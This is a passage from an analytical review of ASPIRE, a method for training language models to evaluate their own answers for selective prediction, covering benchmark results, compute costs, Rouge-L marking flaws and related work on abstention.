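Because g adds weighted logarithms, it ranks answers in the same order as the product f_norm^0.75 × P(correct)^0.25. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) describes CoCoA, a later method that also multiplies two signals, an uncertainty based on likelihood and a measure of how much sampled answers differ from the one given. The product also worked well in CoCoA's experiments, although the choice to multiply was heuristic.

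### Which mistakes to learn from

The model can only learn to recognize its mistakes if the training examples resemble them. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing beam search with ordinary random sampling at three temperatures. A low temperature makes the model choose its likeliest tokens almost every time, and a high one makes unlikely tokens more common. On CoQA, the AUROC was:

| How the training answers were sampled | GPT2-XL | OPT-2.7B |
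|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | 74.22% | 77.96% |
| Temperature 1 | 76.15% | 79.86% |
| Temperature 2 | 72.96% | 77.91% |
| Beam search | 78.32% | 80.25% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the model mostly repeats the same answer, so there are few different mistakes to train θs on. At 2, the answers vary, but many would hardly ever come up in use. Telling these apart from right answers is presumably easy, and doesn't prepare the model for a plausible mistake such as "Vitamin C" in the blood-clotting example. For GPT2-XL, sampling at 2 made self-evaluation barely better than likelihood alone, which gave 72.79%.

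Variety mattered less on TriviaQA, where OPT-2.7B got 84.28% at a temperature of 0.1 and 84.44% with beam search. Chen and colleagues conclude that beam search and a temperature of 1 work about equally well. That holds for OPT-2.7B, but beam search is ahead by more than two points with GPT2-XL on CoQA.

Beam search also has the practical advantage of always returning distinct answers. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that when a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, sampled ten short answers to a TriviaQA question, 30–50% of them repeated earlier ones. They were using the answers to measure uncertainty at the time of use, but duplicates would also waste training examples.

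### What it costs

To write an answer of 20 tokens, a model needs up to 21 forward passes (runs through the network), one to read the question and one for each token. ASPIRE adds one pass to read θs and compute the self-evaluation score, and it can reuse stored results from writing the answer. Semantic entropy requires the model to write ten more answers, which adds about 200 passes. This is because a model can read a finished text in one parallel pass but has to write a new one token by token, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) explains. Perplexity takes as little compute as ASPIRE, so ASPIRE's only advantage over it is better ranking.

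Counting passes can exaggerate the difference in waiting time, because a graphics processor can generate the ten answers in parallel. The extra samples still take up computing capacity, which matters more for a busy service than for a single user.

ASPIRE also moves much of the computation to training. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) likewise trains a small add-on so that the model doesn't have to sample extra answers in use. Chen and colleagues say ASPIRE has the same training complexity as ordinary soft prompt tuning, but their analysis leaves out the answer-sampling stage. With 50,000 training questions, the model has to generate up to 500,000 answers before self-evaluation learning can begin. Semantic entropy would generate as many extra answers over 50,000 user questions, so if we count only sampled answers, ASPIRE starts to save computation only after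 users have asked that many questions.

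## What the ASPIRE experiments showed and how far they reach

The extra training is worthwhile only if ASPIRE ranks answers clearly better than scores that don't require it. Chen and colleagues tested this on CoQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with five worked examples before each TriviaQA question. They used three sizes each of GPT-2 and OPT, two older families of openly available language models. The largest model they tuned was OPT-2.7B. They trained each model on 50,000 questions from one dataset and tested it on 5,928 to 8,000 others from the same dataset. An answer counted as correct if its Rouge-L score exceeded 0.7.

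These are the results for OPT-2.7B after task-specific tuning. The best baseline is semantic entropy on CoQA and SQuAD, and predictive entropy on TriviaQA.

| | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.45% | 29.21% | 83.27% |
| AUACC, best baseline | 91.23% | 53.91% | 93.21% |
| AUACC, ASPIRE | 92.63% | 55.06% | 94.73% |
| AUACC, perfect ranking | 97.95% | 65.16% | 98.52% |
| AUROC, best baseline | 74.61% | 82.19% | 76.53% |
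| AUROC, ASPIRE | 80.25% | 84.44% | 82.60% |

ASPIRE improves AUACC by between 1.15 and 1.52 points. These gains look small partly because the baselines were already close to the highest possible score. ASPIRE closes about a fifth of the gap between the best baseline and a perfect ranking on CoQA, 29% on SQuAD, and only 10% on TriviaQA.

ASPIRE beat all five baselines on both measures, for all six tuned models and all three datasets, with a median AUACC lead of 1.30 points. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, but luck alone is unlikely to produce a lead in all 18 cases. Chen and colleagues expect similar improvements in larger models, which their results only partly support. On CoQA, the AUROC lead grows from 2.2 points with the smallest OPT model to 5.6 with OPT-2.7B, but there is no such trend across the GPT-2 models.

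### Better answers and better ranking

Most of the improvement over an untuned model comes from the first stage of training, task-specific tuning. On CoQA, untuned OPT-2.7B with semantic entropy has an AUACC of 76.31%. Tuning the model and still using semantic entropy raises this to 91.23%, and learned self-evaluation adds the last 1.40 points, less than a tenth of the total gain.

Tuning helps mainly by improving the answers. It raises accuracy on CoQA from 60.68% to 80.45%, and at that accuracy even a random score would have an AUACC of about 80%, which is more than the untuned model achieves with semantic entropy. Semantic entropy's AUACC rises most on SQuAD, from 51.53% to 93.21%. Some of that gain may come from the format of the answers, because an untuned model that answers in a full sentence can fail the Rouge-L test even when the sentence contains the right answer, and tuning teaches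 it to be as brief as the reference answers.

Self-evaluation contributes more to the ranking than tuning does on CoQA, where tuning raises semantic entropy's AUROC by 3.65 points and ASPIRE adds another 5.64. On the other two datasets, tuning contributes slightly more.

### How many training questions it needs

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of training questions while holding the number of training steps at 50,000. On CoQA, OPT-2.7B with ASPIRE got:

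| Training questions | AUACC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80.87% | 67.01% |
| 2,000 | 85.71% | 73.72% |
| 5,000 | 87.83% | 74.58% |
| 10,000 | 90.46% | 78.29% |
| 50,000 | 92.63% | 80.25% |

Jha and his coauthors conclude that about 2,000 training questions are enough to beat the baselines by a large margin. But the baselines in this test use the untuned model, so the margin includes the accuracy gained from task-specific tuning. With 1,000 questions, ASPIRE ranks CoQA answers worse than semantic entropy does on the untuned model (AUROC of 67.01% against 70.96%), and its higher AUACC comes entirely from more accurate answers. With 2,000 questions on TriviaQA, its AUROC is only 0.3 points above the best untuned baseline.

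A fairer test would apply semantic entropy to a model tuned on the same 2,000 questions. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much labelled data self-evaluation learning needs to beat the alternatives.

### Two larger claims

In their Google blog post, Chen and Yoon write that ASPIRE improves AUROC on CoQA "from 51.3% to 80.3% compared to the baselines", a 29-point gain. The 51.3% figure matches the near-chance result of P(True) on an untuned OPT-30B, a different model from the one that reached 80.3%. ASPIRE improves on the best baseline for the same tuned model by 5.7 points, from 74.6% to 80.3%.

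The blog post and the paper also claim that OPT-2.7B with ASPIRE beats OPT-30B, a model eleven times its size, at selective prediction. The most striking case is TriviaQA, where OPT-30B is more accurate (39.36% against 29.21%) but has an AUACC of at best 36.92%, compared with 55.06% for OPT-2.7B with ASPIRE.

However, Chen and colleagues tried only the two prompted scores, Self-eval and P(True), on OPT-30B. An AUACC of 36.92% is below the model's accuracy, so a random score would have done better. Perplexity, which is based on likelihood, would probably have done much better. To match ASPIRE's 55.06%, OPT-30B needs a score that closes 43% of the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one. On the same dataset, perplexity closes 48% of the gap with untuned OPT-1.3B and 59% with untuned OPT-2.7B. If it closed only 48% with OPT-30B, the large model's AUACC would be about 57%, higher than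 the small model's 55.06% with ASPIRE.

The claim is better supported on the other two datasets, where tuning made the small model more accurate than the large one. On SQuAD, even a perfect ranking would give OPT-30B an AUACC of only 77.9%. This is a good argument for tuning a small model on the task, but it is weak evidence about self-evaluation.

Chen and colleagues conclude that prompted self-evaluation is "not effective for high capacity LLMs". Ren and colleagues (2023) found otherwise with PaLM-2 and GPT-3, large models from Google and OpenAI, in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*. They asked the model either to choose among several candidate answers or to judge a single one, and some versions included "None of the above" as an option. On questions about common misconceptions and on summaries of online posts, these scores improved accuracy and correlated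 better with text quality.

The result can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Phalod tested Qwen-1.5B on questions about misconceptions and found that one prompt raised AUROC by 0.9 points over average token likelihood, while another lowered it by 6.3. The failure of two prompts on one 30-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence about large models in general.

### Right answers marked wrong

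All of these accuracy and ranking figures are based on using Rouge-L to classify answers as right or wrong, which can fail. In one example from the ASPIRE paper, the model was asked who directed the CIA from 1976 to 1981 and answered "George H W Bush". The reference answer is "George Bush". The two shared words make up all of the reference but only half of the model's answer, so the Rouge-L score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. That is just under the 0.7 cutoff, and Chen and colleagues list the answer as wrong.

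They present it as a success for ASPIRE, which gave the answer a lower selection score than any of their four examples of correct answers. Any sensible marking would count the answer as correct, so the low score was a mistake.

The same problem may give ASPIRE an unfair advantage. Self-evaluation learning also uses Rouge-L to mark answers, so a fuller version of a name can count as wrong during training too. The soft prompt may therefore learn partly to recognize answers whose wording differs from the dataset's. This would help on a test marked the same way, and the baselines never train on such marks. Nobody seems to have re-marked the answers to measure how much of ASPIRE's lead depends on this.

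Chen and colleagues defend the strict threshold on the grounds that in safety-critical uses, accepting a wrong answer costs more than rejecting a right one. They also checked it by hand, labelling 200 answers per dataset whose Rouge-L scores lay strictly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.7 they found:

| | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers marked wrong that really were wrong | 93.5% | 86.8% | 76.2% |
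| Share of wrong answers that the marking caught | 90.0% | 98.8% | 94.2% |

Nearly a quarter of the partly matching SQuAD answers marked wrong were right. The check leaves out right answers that share no words with the reference, since Chen and colleagues assume that a score of 0 nearly always means a wrong answer.

Their defence makes sense for reported accuracy, because strict marking keeps the figure conservative. It works less well for comparing selection scores, because strict marking penalises a score for correctly rating "George H W Bush" as reliable. A user who is worried about wrong answers can raise the threshold for accepting answers without changing what counts as right. ASPIRE kept its lead when Chen and colleagues raised the marking threshold to 0.8 and 0.9, but this only tests stricter marking. At 0.9, about 30% of the partly matching SQuAD answers that were marked wrong were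 actually right.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the choice of marker can matter by comparing Rouge-L with GPT-4o-mini. For Mistral-7B on real search-engine questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 85.2% and semantic entropy 83.6% under Rouge-L. When GPT-4o-mini marked the same answers, perplexity fell to 58.4% and semantic entropy to 72.9%, reversing their ranking. But for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, both scores improved under GPT-4o-mini.

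Those experiments used a lenient Rouge-L threshold of 0.3, which mostly errs by accepting wrong answers as correct. In Chen and colleagues' own check, that threshold caught only 22.5% of the wrong CoQA answers. The size of the drop therefore doesn't apply to ASPIRE, but the reversal is still a reason to be cautious about a lead of a few points.

### Trained self-evaluation in larger models

There seems to be no published test of ASPIRE itself on a model larger than OPT-2.7B, and no later paper that runs it as a baseline. The nearest thing to a test is in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), where Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe ASPIRE as the work closest to their own method, TAPS. They first use reinforcement learning to train a model purely for accuracy, then use a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. One of these scores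 comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and learns to identify correct answers from labelled examples.

They compared TAPS with three methods that train the model itself to abstain, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. With the probe, TAPS had a lower error rate than the strongest rival, TruthRL, in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average error rate was 1.5 points lower.

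Two of their findings bear on ASPIRE. First, accuracy training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 points on average, which agrees with the finding on CoQA that better answers account for most of the gain. Second, semantic entropy did as well as the trained probe or slightly better before accuracy training, but afterwards the probe's average error rate was 1.1 to 3.0 points lower. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, particularly in Llama-3.1-8B, and a probe fitted afterwards could adjust to the change. ASPIRE also trains the model to answer first and then to judge its answers, so this is fairly good indirect support for its design.

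Training a model to express its confidence has worked less reliably. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B to state the probability that its answer was right. In two of the three training runs, the resulting model output 29% for almost every answer. The same recipe worked in the one run on Qwen2.5-7B. Moon used only 2,276 training questions, and the targets were adjusted P(True) scores instead of right-or-wrong labels, so the failure on OLMo doesn't show that ASPIRE's training would fail on that model.

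Newer models may need much less training data than ASPIRE used. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) describes a method that improves self-evaluation with about 160 distinct examples, on the theory that the base model already has the ability and training only has to draw it out. Chen and colleagues had a similar idea when they chose soft prompts. Unlike ASPIRE, the newer method trains a model to predict the scores that a separate judge would give its answer on several qualities.

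Correctness labels may not be necessary either. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), six open models of up to 8 billion parameters used their own token probabilities, rather than labels, to learn when to abstain. The experiments detected no difference from training on labelled answers. *Circe* (2026) requires no training. Like ASPIRE, it gains from combining two kinds of evidence, in this case signals from inside the network and the confidence of the output. It had the highest AUROC in 18 of 20 pairings of a model with a subject area.

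Chen and colleagues always trained and tested ASPIRE on the same dataset, so how well it works across subjects is also unknown. A result from Moon suggests that at least the threshold may not transfer between datasets. Moon used labelled TriviaQA answers to convert P(True) into a probability of being right, and had 12 versions of small open models answer PopQA questions only when this probability exceeded 75%. They answered 29% of the questions and on average scored worse than if they had answered none. When Moon used PopQA for the conversion and TriviaQA for the test, the converted scores were merely too cautious.

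Task-specific tuning still looks worthwhile for specialized work. In *MADE* (2026), a benchmark of reports about faulty medical devices, fine-tuned models were the most reliable for deciding which cases to send to a person. Asking Llama-3.1-70B and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to state their own uncertainty worked poorly. But MADE's task is assigning categories to reports, so it tests task-specific tuning in general more than ASPIRE's way of scoring written answers.

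### Abstention in frontier and reasoning models

Leading commercial models also have confidence signals, and these affect when the models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's rescaled token probabilities closely tracked its error rate and predicted when it would decline a question. It had a 50% chance of abstaining when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

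Getting a model to use a threshold the user chooses is harder. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and they want the scoring of existing benchmarks changed. In one version, the prompt states a threshold t, and a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Moon recounts that Kalai and colleagues tried this on four frontier models, which abstained more as t rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored less than they would have by never answering.

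Changing the threshold had little effect on Moon's smaller models. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A threshold applied outside the model, as in ASPIRE, avoids this problem.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have done worse at abstaining in some tests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should often decline, for example because they rest on a false premise or omit necessary information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. The models tested were those of mid-2025, so the figures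 may not describe current ones. The task also differs from ASPIRE's, since every question in CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD 1.1 has a reference answer and the model only has to judge whether it found that answer.

A trained score might still help with unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but answer both anyway. ASPIRE's second soft prompt is a way to turn that kind of internal information into a usable score, but it would have to be trained on data that includes unanswerable questions, and no one seems to have tried this.
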